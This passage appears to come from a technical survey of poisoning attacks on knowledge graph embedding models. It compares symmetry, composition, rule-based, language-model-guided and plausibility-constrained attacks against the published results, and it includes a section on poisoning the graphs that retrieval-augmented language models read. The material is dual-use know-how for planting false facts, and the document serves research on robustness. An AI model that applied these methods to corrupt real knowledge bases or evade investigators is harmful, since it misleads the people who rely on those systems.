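Symmetry fixes the relation and one of the entities, so the attacker only has to choose the other entity from |E| options. For t targets, the work is therefore about t × |E| instead of t × |E| × |R|. With the 3,342 DistMult targets on FB15k-237, that is 48 million scores for each side of the target, compared with 11.5 billion.

The saving is larger for composition. FB15k-237 has 56,169 ordered pairs of relations, and about 12 trillion combinations of two relations, a linking entity and a decoy entity for one side of one target. The attacker compares the relation pairs once for the whole graph. For each target, the rank and cosine heuristics then need roughly |E| scores to find a decoy, and finding the linking entity takes a few times |E| more.

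The soft truth heuristic takes more computation because it has to consider the decoy and the linking entity together. It groups the possible linking entities into k clusters, finds the best decoy for each cluster and keeps the best overall. The 200 clusters used for DistMult on FB15k-237 give about 2.9 million combinations per side. Bhardwaj describes the general principle as turning the factors of a product into the terms of a sum.

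The table gives the time in seconds to select the additions for all targets on WN18.

| Attack | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, near the target | 10 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Symmetry | 20–23 | 27–35 | 23–26 | 23–32 |
| Inversion | 11–15 | 16–20 | 23–31 | 21–32 |
| Composition, rank or cosine | 22–35 | 32–68 | 32–38 | 20–21 |
| Composition, soft truth | 2,750 | 1,574 | 6,070 | 470 |
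| Sampled search of Zhang and colleagues | 94 | 256 | 667 | 82 |

Random selection takes 8 to 11 seconds without scoring anything, so overhead probably accounts for up to half the time for symmetry. Composition with soft truth scores is slower than the sampled search it was meant to improve on, even before counting the time for clustering.

The attacker gains this speed by leaving most of the candidates unexamined. On FB15k-237, the symmetry attack covers only one in 237 of the triples with Karl as object. It can't find an addition that changes the apparent type of an entity through an unrelated relation, as CRIAGE did when it gave a district the gender Amsterdam. The attacker also doesn't revisit its choices, so if the closest pair of relations has no good linking entity, it doesn't try the next pair. Because the method uses one decoy per side, it ignores additions that would raise fifty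 competitors slightly.

### Symmetry did best

The table shows the targets' MRR after retraining, with the best of the three decoy heuristics for each pattern.

| Model and graph | Clean | Random, near | Sampled search | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18RR | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx, WN18RR | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
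| ConvE, WN18RR | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE, WN18RR | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| ComplEx, FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| TransE, FB15k-237 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

On WN18RR, symmetry is the first attack in this literature to beat random additions by a wide margin on all three multiplicative models. DistMult's score fell from 0.90 to 0.57, and random additions account for only 0.04 of that drop. On FB15k-237 it fell from 0.61 to 0.46, but random additions alone lowered it to 0.54, so choosing the additions carefully accounts for the other 0.08. To two decimals, symmetry only ties with the sampled search for TransE on WN18RR and ComplEx on FB15k-237, although Bhardwaj and colleagues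 wrote that their attacks beat the earlier ones in all cases. No single decoy heuristic was best throughout, so an attacker would have to try all three and retrain the model each time to get these results.

The attack succeeds on DistMult because the model gives a fact and its reverse the same score. Adding (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) therefore also trains the model on the decoy, (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob). The decoy stays in the filtered ranking, so symmetry completely bypasses the rule against adding decoys.

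Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this explanation to ComplEx and ConvE, whose scoring functions they also describe as symmetric. That is less convincing, because both models can give the two directions different scores. The models more likely learned symmetry from the graph. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the rotation model mentioned earlier, lists symmetry among the main patterns in WN18RR.

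Under TransE, the added triple doesn't support the decoy. Suppose training on (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) moves Karl exactly to Bob plus affiliated_with. The distance from Karl plus affiliated_with to Bob is then twice the length of the affiliated_with vector, or about 4.5 if that vector is (1, 2). Any damage must come from moving Karl, which is also how Bhardwaj and colleagues explain it. Zhang and colleagues used the same mechanism, and the two attacks did equally well on WN18RR.

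### How far a target can fall

Each decoy that overtakes the target lowers its rank by one place. For ComplEx on WN18RR, the share of correct answers in first place fell from 0.84 to 0.24 under the soft truth version of symmetry. If every displaced answer had fallen to second place, MRR would have dropped by 0.30. It actually dropped by 0.33, so most of the displaced answers probably fell only a place or two, which is what the attack was designed to achieve.

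A few targets fell much further. In the same experiment, (date, hypernym, month), which classifies one sense of "date" as a kind of month, dropped by more than 13,000 places after the attacker added (month, hypernym, week) and a triple making the noun "date" a broader term for the verb. One decoy per side can't cause a drop that large, so the additions must have moved the vectors of "date" or "month" a long way. Symmetry is also an odd explanation here, because hypernym runs in only one direction. Bhardwaj notes that the relations the attack exploited were often not symmetric and attributes the effect to the structure of the graph around the target.

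The number of recorded facts near the target seems to affect how far its rank falls. The date target has 11 neighbouring triples, while a target with the same relation whose rank changed least or not at all has 146. On FB15k-237, the same version of the attack caused its largest drop, 1,292 places, for a triple that put Oprah Winfrey on the Time 100 list and had 76 neighbours. These are extreme cases picked from over a thousand targets, so they illustrate the relationship but don't measure it.

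### Inversion without inverse relations

The first step looks for an inverse relation, but WN18RR and FB15k-237 contain none. It still returns a relation, because one is always closest. On WN18RR it paired hypernym with derivationally_related_form, which links words such as "feverish" and "pyrexia". On FB15k-237 it treated the languages of a television programme as the inverse of a web page's category, so the attack on a fact about Coldplay's official website added the false fact that Coldplay is the language of a programme called Lead vocalist.

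To test whether the missing relations were the problem, Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the experiment on WN18, which still has its inverse relations. For ComplEx, inversion became the best attack and lowered MRR from 0.99 to 0.84. Symmetry lowered it to 0.89, and random additions left it at 0.99.

Inversion did little or no better than random additions against the other three models. It took DistMult to 0.79 and ConvE to 0.78, each 0.01 below random additions. For TransE, it did less damage than random additions near the target (0.51 against 0.46). The presence of inverse relations is therefore not enough to make the attack work. For DistMult, a likely cause is the faulty algebra in the first step, since a search for the relation with the most similar vector would probably have found the true inverse and made the attack almost identical to the symmetry attack.

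### Why composition improved TransE

On WN18RR, the composition attack raised TransE's MRR from 0.36 to 0.53, so the poisoned model predicted the targets better than the clean one. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the attack had also improved the decoys' ranks, as intended. They suggested that TransE is so sensitive to composition that adding the pattern helps it everywhere. The effect was weaker on FB15k-237, where MRR rose from 0.63 to at most 0.69. They attributed this to FB15k-237 already containing compositions, while WN18RR contains none.

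The first part fits what Kim and Kim describe, because in TransE a composition depends only on relation vectors shared across the whole graph. The second part conflicts with Sun and colleagues' statement that composition is one of the main patterns in WN18RR. Neither paper gives a count of instances of the pattern.

A bigger difficulty is that the soft truth version of the symmetry attack raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR even further, to 0.57, and on WN18 from 0.65 to 0.74. Those additions contain no compositions, so sensitivity to composition can't fully explain these results.

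A fault in the clean model may be part of the reason. As Sun and colleagues point out, TransE can represent a symmetric relation only with a vector of zeros, because moving by r twice has to lead back to the start. If affiliated_with is (0, 0), then Karl plus affiliated_with is Karl, so the model ranks Karl himself first among the entities Karl might be affiliated with, and the correct answer can be second at best. This would explain why the clean TransE model ranked only 3% of correct answers first on WN18RR, even though every target was in its top ten.

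After the composition attacks, that share was between 27% and 32%, and after the symmetry attack it was 36%. The composition attack adds up to 4,780 triples, or 5.5% of the training graph. If these triples push some relation vectors away from zero, entities would stop ranking first as answers to questions about themselves, and correct answers would move up. But other versions of the symmetry attack also add thousands of one-way triples and did not have this effect, so this explanation is incomplete at best. Comparing the entities that ranked first before and after the attack would show whether it is right.

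### Copying the most influential fact

In the paper on instance attribution, Bhardwaj and colleagues create each addition by copying the recorded triple near the target that has the highest estimated influence. They keep the entity it shares with the target and replace the other entity with the one least similar to it. If (Karl, works_with, Joe) has the highest estimate and Bob is the entity least similar to Joe, the attacker adds (Karl, works_with, Bob). They measure similarity by the cosine between the entities' vectors for multiplicative models, and by the distance between them for TransE.

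Finding the replacement entity takes |E| comparisons, or 14,505 on FB15k-237, because the copied triple supplies the relation and the other entity. The attacker also has to rank the triples already near the target, but there are usually only dozens.

The procedure doesn't estimate how the new triple will affect the target. The attacker leaves the influential triple in the graph and hopes that a neighbouring triple meant to contradict it will weaken its influence. The two triples may not conflict, though, since Karl can work with both Joe and Bob.

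The idea has some basis, at least under DistMult. The recorded triple pulls Karl towards (2, 2), the product of the vectors for works_with and Joe, and the copy pulls him towards (−1, −1), which lowers the target's score. In a real model, the two pulls probably oppose each other less directly. If 14,505 vectors of 200 numbers pointed in random directions, the one least similar to Joe's would have a cosine of only about −0.3 with it, so most of the copy's pull would be at right angles to the recorded triple's. Learned vectors are not random, but one exactly opposite to Joe's is still unlikely.

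On WN18RR the method often comes close to the symmetry attack. For each of seven influence estimates, Bhardwaj gives the ComplEx target that fell furthest after a deletion. In every case the influential triple is the target's reverse. Suppose the target is (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) and the graph contains its reverse, (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl). Copying the reverse and replacing Joe with the least similar entity gives (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl), the same triple the symmetry attack adds when it chooses decoys by cosine distance.

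The results suggest that the additions worked by raising the scores of decoys. For DistMult on WN18RR, most of the estimates led to an MRR of about 0.89, down from 1.00, with 78% or 79% of correct answers still in first place. If every displaced answer fell to second place, a drop of 0.22 in Hits@1 would lower MRR by 0.11, which matches these results. An attack that badly damaged the target's own score would have pushed at least some answers much further down.

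### The copy that keeps the hierarchy

TransE on WN18RR was again the exception. Additions made from influential triples did no better than random ones, although deleting the same influential triples had worked well. One random addition near each target lowered MRR from 1.00 to 0.76. Additions made from influential triples lowered it to 0.77 at best, when influence functions were used to choose the triples, and only to 0.87 when the cosine of feature vectors was used.

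Bhardwaj and colleagues traced this to hierarchical relations such as has_part. Suppose the target is (engine, has_part, piston) and the most influential triple is (car, has_part, engine). Deleting that triple removes the engine's place in the hierarchy. The addition attack instead adds a copy with "car" replaced by a distant entity, such as (violin, has_part, engine). This still puts the engine one has_part step below something, so TransE can continue to place the piston one step below the engine. The addition therefore repeats the structure that the attacker needed to break. With the cosine estimate, the influential triple had the same relation as the target in 13 of the 15 cases.

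There are so few targets that MRR drops by 0.033 when just one of them falls from first to second place on both sides. The gap between 0.76 and 0.87 is equivalent to about three targets falling this way, so it could be due to chance, even though the explanation for it is plausible.

In 2025, *LLMAtKGE* reran the additions based on influence functions and again found that they did less damage than random ones to TransE on WN18RR, leaving an MRR of 0.86 compared with 0.82. The targets were again limited to facts that TransE had ranked first, so the sample was probably small here too. On FB15k-237, the additions beat random ones only for ConvE, by 0.03, and did slightly worse for the other three models.

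### The two methods side by side

Bhardwaj compared the two strategies on ComplEx, with the same targets and two additions per target. For the attribution method, the attacker made these additions by copying the two most influential triples.

| Additions | MRR, WN18RR | MRR, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Random, near the target | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Copies, feature similarity | 0.80–0.85 | 0.54–0.55 |
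| Copies, gradient similarity | 0.75–0.76 | 0.54 |
| Symmetry | 0.56 | 0.51 |

On FB15k-237, the copies did no more damage than random additions. On WN18RR, the copies based on gradients did more damage than random additions, but symmetry's margin over random was more than three times as large. If the most influential triple is usually the target's reverse, copying it raises a decoy on only one side, whereas symmetry always raises one on each side, which could account for much of the difference.

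Symmetry was also faster. With DistMult on FB15k-237, it took about 10 seconds to select the additions for all targets, while feature similarity took 10 to 13 seconds and gradient similarity took about half an hour. The comparison leaves out influence functions, which would have taken about 44 hours at the earlier rate of 48 seconds per target.

Bhardwaj suggests that symmetry does best because it targets the rank, which the experiments measure, while the copies target the score. This difference also limits what the attack could do to a real system. Putting Bob above Joe protects Joe if the bank's investigators look only at the model's top answer for Karl. But if they follow up every link above a plausibility threshold, they will still investigate Joe unless his own score falls. The published tables give only ranks, so they don't show whether the attack lowers scores.

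## How are additions chosen without access to the model?

Someone who edits Wikidata can download the whole graph but can't see the vectors of a model that a company later trains on it. Without the vectors, the attacker can't compute gradients or find the entity least similar to Joe, and still has millions of possible additions to choose from. Researchers have tried choosing additions with logical rules mined from the graph, language models that read the names and descriptions of entities, and the plausibility scores that a prediction service returns.

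### Rules that explain a prediction

In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022) look for the rule that best explains why a model would predict the target. They mine the rules with AnyBURL, a program that gives each rule a confidence, the share of its predictions that are correct. On FB15k-237, for example, the rule that people have the nationality of their country of birth has a confidence of 0.76.

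They use only three kinds of short rule. The first kind has a single premise about the same two entities, such as symmetry and inversion. The second composes two triples. The third is about particular entities, such as the rule that a nutrient found in milk is also found in cheese (0.86).

Suppose that Karl works for Apex, that Joe owns Apex, and that the most confident rule predicting the target says that people are affiliated with the owner of the company they work for. The attacker picks one of the two recorded triples at random, say (Karl, works_for, Apex). A deletion attack removes it. An addition attack leaves it in the graph and adds a false variant:

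1. Draw a random triple from the graph and take its subject or its object, for example Account17.
2. Put this entity into the chosen triple so that the result still mentions Karl or Joe, which gives (Karl, works_for, Account17).
3. If Account17 already appears as somebody's employer, draw again.

The last step deliberately makes the added fact absurd. The attack searches the rules but hardly searches the possible additions. It doesn't compare replacement entities, estimate the new triple's effect, or consider relations outside the chosen rule, so it is very fast. Betz and colleagues gave AnyBURL 100 seconds to learn the rules for a graph, and each attack then took about 0.05 seconds.

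The table shows MRR after one addition for each of 100 targets, averaged over five runs. All targets started at 1.00. The white-box column gives the MRR for the most damaging of seven attacks that use the model's vectors or gradients.

| Model and graph | Retraining only | Random addition | Best white-box | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18RR | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
| ComplEx, WN18RR | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
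| ConvE, WN18RR | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.878 |
| DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| ComplEx, FB15k-237 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.799 |

On WN18RR, the rules did more damage than any of the white-box attacks, although the attacker saw only the graph. On FB15k-237, the rules beat random additions by at most 0.03, and with ConvE, random additions did more damage.

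The success on WN18RR probably comes from symmetry again. Betz and colleagues found that many target triples have their reverse in the training graph. For example, "break" and "breakable" are each listed as a derivationally related form of the other. The rule that this relation is symmetric has a confidence of 0.92. If the attacker replaces "break" in the reverse triple with a random word, that word becomes a decoy, as in the symmetry attack. This explanation fits the results for DistMult, where Hits@1 fell by 0.243 and MRR by 0.124, about half as much, as expected if most displaced answers fell only to second place.

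Attacks are less effective on FB15k-237 because its facts have more support. One target was the fact that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese. The rule-based explanation was her birth in Tokyo, but the graph also records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor, and rules derive her nationality from each of these facts.

### A flaw in the older measurements

Betz and colleagues also found a fault in how the attribution paper by Bhardwaj's group measured damage. After the attack, the older protocol kept only the target triples from the test data in the filter. Another correct answer to the same query, such as Maria, therefore returned to the ranking if it came from the test data, and could push Joe into second place even if the attack had done nothing.

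The protocol took deleted triples out of the filter, so a deletion attack could appear to succeed just by removing a true fact that the model ranked above the target. With ComplEx on FB15k-237, this change of filter lowered MRR from 1.00 to 0.76 without any retraining. The complete deletion attack lowered it to 0.62.

The flaw in the filter probably explains much of the damage that random edits seemed to do on this graph. In the attribution paper, DistMult had an MRR of 0.65 after one random addition near each target. With the corrected filter, the MRR is 0.87, the same as after retraining on the clean graph. Differences between training runs therefore account for a drop of about 0.13, and most of the remaining 0.22 probably came from the flawed filter.

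Correcting the filter also removes part of the conflict with Lonardi and colleagues, whose retrained models were surprisingly stable. With the corrected filter, deleting a random fact near each target displaced 19% of ComplEx's correct answers on FB15k-237, compared with about half under the old protocol. The flaw matters less for the earlier comparisons between chosen and random additions because both used the same filter.

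### Corrupting rules to damage the whole model

Rules can also guide an attacker who doesn't know which facts the model will have to predict. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) learn rules with a neural method called NCRL and take the ten least reliable for each relation. They then corrupt these rules and add the false facts that the corrupted rules imply.

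Suppose one of the weak rules says that a person who sues a company is affiliated with the company's owner.

1. The attacker picks one of the two relations in the premise at random, say sues, and replaces it with the relation that correlates with it most strongly. The correlation is

   cor(r → r′) = (entities that have both r and r′) / (entities that have r),

   where an entity has a relation if it appears in a triple with it. If 60 of the 100 entities that have sues also have banks_with, the correlation is 0.6.
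2. If no other relation scores higher, the corrupted rule says that people are affiliated with the owner of their bank.
3. The attacker applies this rule to the graph, and every customer of every bank with a recorded owner yields a false triple.
4. The attacker samples from the false triples of all the corrupted rules, in line with how common each relation is, until the budget is used up.

Choosing replacement relations by correlation keeps the corrupted rules applicable to entities in the graph. If the attacker replaced sues with a relation between films and actors, there might be no entity in the graph that satisfies the rule's premise. In a test on WN18RR, replacing relations at random left DistMult's MRR at 0.399, slightly above the clean model's 0.393. Choosing the replacements by correlation lowered it to 0.244.

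The attack needs to search at most 2,370 rules on FB15k-237 and 110 on WN18RR. Every rule in the main experiments has two triples in its premise, so the attack only considers false triples that join entities already two links apart. It does not estimate the effect of any individual triple.

To choose deletions, Zhao and colleagues use the 50 most reliable rules for each relation. They score each recorded triple by the confidences of the rules that predict it and delete the highest-scoring triples.

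The budgets ranged from 5% to 25% of the training triples. The table gives MRR over the whole test set for the 10% budget, which is about 27,200 edits on FB15k-237 and 8,700 on WN18RR.

| Model and graph | Clean | Random additions | Rule additions | Random deletions | Rule deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, FB15k-237 | 0.294 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.268 | 0.267 |
| DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.254 | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.235 | 0.231 |
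| ComplEx, FB15k-237 | 0.270 | 0.276 | 0.259 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| R-GCN, FB15k-237 | 0.277 | 0.255 | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| CompGCN, FB15k-237 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.348 | 0.304 | 0.317 |
| RNNLogic, FB15k-237 | 0.331 | 0.332 | 0.324 | 0.292 | 0.250 |
| NCRL, FB15k-237 | 0.407 | 0.362 | 0.344 | 0.422 | 0.343 |
| TransE, WN18RR | 0.202 | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.183 | 0.179 |
| DistMult, WN18RR | 0.393 | 0.396 | 0.244 | 0.355 | 0.334 |
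| ComplEx, WN18RR | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.387 |
| R-GCN, WN18RR | 0.375 | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| CompGCN, WN18RR | 0.464 | 0.444 | 0.458 | 0.405 | 0.376 |
| RNNLogic, WN18RR | 0.464 | 0.441 | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.329 |
| NCRL, WN18RR | 0.235 | 0.214 | 0.186 | 0.267 | 0.240 |

The rule-based additions had their largest effects on DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, where random additions did almost nothing. Most affected answers did not fall far. DistMult's MRR dropped by 38%, but the share of correct answers in the top ten fell only from 53% to 48%. The false facts seem to have raised a few competitors above many correct answers, much as a targeted attack with decoys would.

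Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Deleting a random tenth of either graph raised NCRL's MRR, which is hard to explain except by chance or some peculiarity of that model.

### Graph neural networks and other newer models

R-GCN and CompGCN are graph neural networks, which build an entity's vector by combining information from linked entities. The rule-based additions hardly worked on them. On WN18RR, random additions harmed both models more than rule-based ones did, and the rule-based additions did not lower R-GCN's MRR.

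Zhao and colleagues suggest that graph neural networks learn more robust representations. That could explain why both kinds of addition had little effect, but not why random triples did more harm than chosen ones. One possible reason is that the corrupted rules only join entities two links apart. A network with two layers already passes information between such entities, so a direct link adds little, whereas a random triple can connect unrelated parts of the graph. Adding false links between entities at different distances would test this.

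RNNLogic and NCRL predict missing facts from learned rules and use no scoring function like DistMult's, so corrupting rules is a natural way to attack them. On WN18RR, the additions lowered both models' MRR well below the random control. The attacker mined the rules with NCRL itself, which may make NCRL look especially vulnerable. When Zhao and colleagues mined them with RNNLogic instead, 48% of NCRL's correct answers stayed in the top ten, compared with 44% when the rules came from NCRL and 53% after random additions. The attack therefore does not depend on mining rules with the target model, although doing so helped on this graph.

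Another option is to train a substitute, called a surrogate model, and attack it. *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) proposed this for systems that answer complex questions, on the grounds that widely used embedding models behave similarly. Zhao and colleagues' baselines provide a test of this approach. The researchers used TransE to calculate the attribution paper's attacks, with random training triples as targets, and added the resulting facts to the graph for all seven models.

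On FB15k-237, the surrogate worked as well as the rules. Additions based on feature similarity lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.236 and ComplEx's to 0.256, slightly below the rule-based results. On WN18RR, they left DistMult's MRR at 0.385, far above the 0.244 that the rules achieved. A composition attack calculated on TransE came closer, lowering it to 0.332. None of the surrogate attacks lowered the MRR of either graph neural network by more than 0.02 beyond what random additions did.

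### Letting a language model choose

Entities in these graphs have names and descriptions, which DistMult and TransE ignore. *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a pretrained language model to turn the text of triples into vectors. It combines the vectors with random walks through the graph to find the recorded facts that matter most to the target.

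*LLMAtKGE* goes further and gives the choice to a language model as a multiple-choice question. The model is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and choosing an addition takes three steps:

1. A filter ranks the recorded triples near the target by how similar their text is to the target's. The language model picks the most influential one from a shortlist of up to 10 on WN18RR or 30 on FB15k-237.
2. Another filter collects entities two or three links from the target and keeps the most central ones by three measures, such as how often an entity lies on the shortest path between others. With 30 entities per measure, the combined list contains 46 entities on average on WN18RR and 58 on FB15k-237.
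3. The language model picks one of these to replace an entity in the influential triple.

The attack is limited to false facts that differ from a recorded fact by one entity. On FB15k-237, the filters discard more than 99% of the 14,505 possible replacement entities, including every entity directly linked to the target, before any reach the language model.

In one example, the target is that "feverish" is a derivationally related form of "pyrexia", and the influential triple is the reverse. The language model replaced "pyrexia" in that triple with "unfitness". Its explanation was that the adjective for unfitness is "unfit", and that the mismatch should confuse the victim. The added fact links "unfitness" to "feverish" by a relation that is nearly always symmetric, so it creates a decoy for the target, just as the rule-based attack does. This is a more likely reason the attack would work than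 the language model's explanation, which doesn't mention symmetry or decoys.

*LLMAtKGE* compared the black-box attacks with one addition per target, using targets that all four victims had ranked first.

| Model and graph | Random | Rules (Betz and colleagues) | Text vectors (Yang and colleagues) | *LLMAtKGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18RR | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ComplEx, WN18RR | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
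| ConvE, WN18RR | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| TransE, WN18RR | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| DistMult, FB15k-237 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| ComplEx, FB15k-237 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| ConvE, FB15k-237 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| TransE, FB15k-237 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The random control's result on FB15k-237 is close to the old figures from Bhardwaj's group and far below the 0.87 that Betz and colleagues measured for DistMult. This study probably used the flawed filter too, so only the differences between columns are very informative.

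For DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, the rules from 2022 clearly did more damage than either language model, even though they chose the replacement entity at random and used a fraction of the computation. The language model did much better than the rules only against TransE on FB15k-237 (an MRR of 0.65 against 0.74), and slightly better against ConvE. In the same comparison, white-box additions based on influence functions left MRR at 0.88 for DistMult and ComplEx on WN18RR, so an attacker gained nothing there from access to the model. But the comparison did not include the symmetry attack, which was the strongest white-box method in 2021.

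Deletions chosen by the language model were much more effective than random deletions on WN18RR, where they left the three multiplicative models with MRRs of 0.14 to 0.21, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for random deletions. On FB15k-237, they lowered MRR by 0.01 to 0.12 more than random deletions did.

All the victim models in this comparison are embedding models. None of the attacks described here has been tried on a completion model that uses a language model to process entity descriptions. Such a model might detect that "unfitness" is unrelated to fever, or it might learn the false fact anyway.

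### Plausibility scores

A service that predicts missing facts may return a score with each answer. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues ask whether an attacker could use these scores to choose which recorded facts to corrupt. They simulate the service by training a surrogate model, which scores every training triple. They sort the triples by score into ten equal bands, draw a random sample from one band, and replace the subject, relation or object of each sampled triple with a random alternative.

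Each edit therefore deletes a true fact and adds a false one, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The scores determine which true facts are deleted, and so which entities the false ones mention. The attacker never scores the false facts and searches only over the ten bands.

The study covers eight models and five graphs, with budgets of 2%, 4% and 6% and six random seeds per setting, for 9,792 experiments in total. The control makes the same kind of replacement in triples drawn from the whole graph. The table gives the percentage drop in test MRR, averaged over the eight models using the published results.

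| Graph | Random, 2% | Best band, 2% | Random, 6% | Best band, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 3.3 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| UMLS | 4.7 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| FB15k-237 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| NELL-995-h100 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 12.2 |
| WN18RR | 3.7 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 19.4 |

The "best band" is the one that did the most damage for each model, graph and budget. Choosing it after seeing the results makes the attack look more effective than it is, because even if the bands made no difference, the worst of ten noisy results would usually be worse than a single random control. An attacker would also have to know in advance which band to use.

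One model, DualE, accounts for much of the gap between the best band and random edits on WN18RR. At 2%, its MRR fell by 37.7% with the best band and 1.3% with random edits. Without DualE, the average falls on that graph are 6.3% and 4.1%. DualE's MRR also fell less at 4% (32.4%) than at 2%, which suggests that its training on this graph is unstable.

The pattern of harmful bands is better evidence that the scores are informative. On the three dense graphs, Kinship, UMLS and FB15k-237, the significant drops are concentrated in the upper half of the scores, though they are less common in the very top band. On the sparse graphs, NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR, they are more often in the lower half. With 1,200 comparisons against the control, about 30 would look significantly harmful by chance at the usual 5% threshold, but these would be spread over all ten bands.

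Memariani and colleagues explain the pattern by how much other evidence supports each fact. In a dense graph, the model has barely learned the facts with low scores, so removing them has little effect. The facts with the highest scores have so much support that removing any one of them also has little effect. In a sparse graph, a fact with a low score may be one of the few that mention a rare entity. An attacker could use this to rule out about half of the recorded triples from the density of the graph alone, but this reduces the search only modestly, and it applies to the deletion half of each edit.

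For future work, they suggest replacing the deleted fact with a false one that the model scores highly. This would make the false fact look plausible but might also make it less harmful, because under the CRIAGE formula, adding a fact that already scores highly barely changes the vectors. Plausibility matters more for attacks such as *MaSS* (2023), which also works without access to the model but aims mainly to avoid detection.

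### Graphs that a language model reads when it answers

The search is easier when a language model looks facts up in the graph at the moment it answers a question. An added triple takes effect at once, so an attacker who can query the system can test the triple by asking the question again, without retraining. There are as many candidates as before, but each takes only one query to test. The attack in *RAG Safety* doesn't use such tests, because it assumes the attacker never sees the system's answers. The attacker uses GPT-4 to generate five wrong answers to a question and another language model to generate chains of relations that might lead to an answer, then adds up to 20 triples that complete those chains with the wrong answers. On 1,628 questions about Freebase, this lowered the F1 score (a combined measure of how correct and complete the answers are) of a system called RoG from 70 to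 38, while 20 random triples per question lowered it only to 67. The three other systems lost between 6 and 17 points from the attack and at most 1 point from random triples.

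## What changes when added facts must pass as genuine?

A careful reader would reject many of the additions described so far, such as the one that made Amsterdam the gender of a Polish district. An attacker who expects checks can use only entities of the right type for each relation, choose facts that look plausible, or add facts some distance from the target. Type and plausibility rules leave fewer candidates to search, but they also remove many of the effective ones. Adding facts farther from the target makes the search larger and weakens the effect of each addition.

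### What a type check leaves

A type check limits each relation to certain kinds of subject and object, so it would reject a fact in which an account owns a person. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a graph from medical papers that contains 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Their attack keeps a candidate only if the graph already has a fact with the same relation between the same types. To show how much such a rule removes, the table counts possible facts with the relation "treatment", assuming that only drugs treat and only diseases are treated.

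| Already decided | Any types | Correct types | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 59,927 | 5,379 | 9% |
| The disease | 59,927 | 16,468 | 27% |
| Neither | 3.6 billion | 88.6 million | 2.5% |

This cuts the work for an attacker with one target by a factor of 4 to 11, which is small compared with the size of the original problem.

The loss of effective candidates matters more. A type check would reject most of CRIAGE's additions, which are meant to change the apparent type of the target's object. It would also stop the symmetry attack on facts like (Karl, owns, Account42), because the attacker would have to add a triple like (Account17, owns, Karl). But it would allow (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl). In WN18RR, where symmetry did the most damage, all the entities are word meanings, so a simple type check would probably stop few additions.

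### The price of plausibility

Because of the factor 1 − φ in CRIAGE's estimate, a false fact to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 pulls on a vector only one ninth as hard as one with a probability of 0.1. But a human editor may judge facts differently from the model. (Karl, works_with, Bob) looks ordinary to a person even if the model gives it a very low probability, so the attacker has more false facts to choose from when the reviewer is a human than when it is a copy of the model.

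Banerjee and colleagues assume a moderator who screens new facts with a completion model. They define the risk of an addition as 1 minus its plausibility score, and the risk of a set as either the sum or the maximum of the individual risks. If the score is a probability, this risk equals the 1 − φ in CRIAGE's estimate. Three facts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a summed risk of 2.4, and so do 24 facts with a probability of 0.9. By CRIAGE's estimate, both sets would also have about the same effect if their joint vectors had the same length and direction. An attacker therefore gains nothing on this estimate just by replacing a few implausible facts with many plausible ones, and has to find facts whose vectors point in a better direction.

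Their attack, RATA, uses reinforcement learning and makes 100 attempts at each target. In each attempt it adds up to 50 facts within the risk budget and then receives a reward:

reward = (1 − 1/T + ε) × (drop in the target's score)

Here T is the length of the attempt and ε is a constant below 1. If ε is close to zero, the reward for a drop achieved in 50 steps is almost twice the reward for the same drop in two steps. This steers the attack towards adding many low-risk facts.

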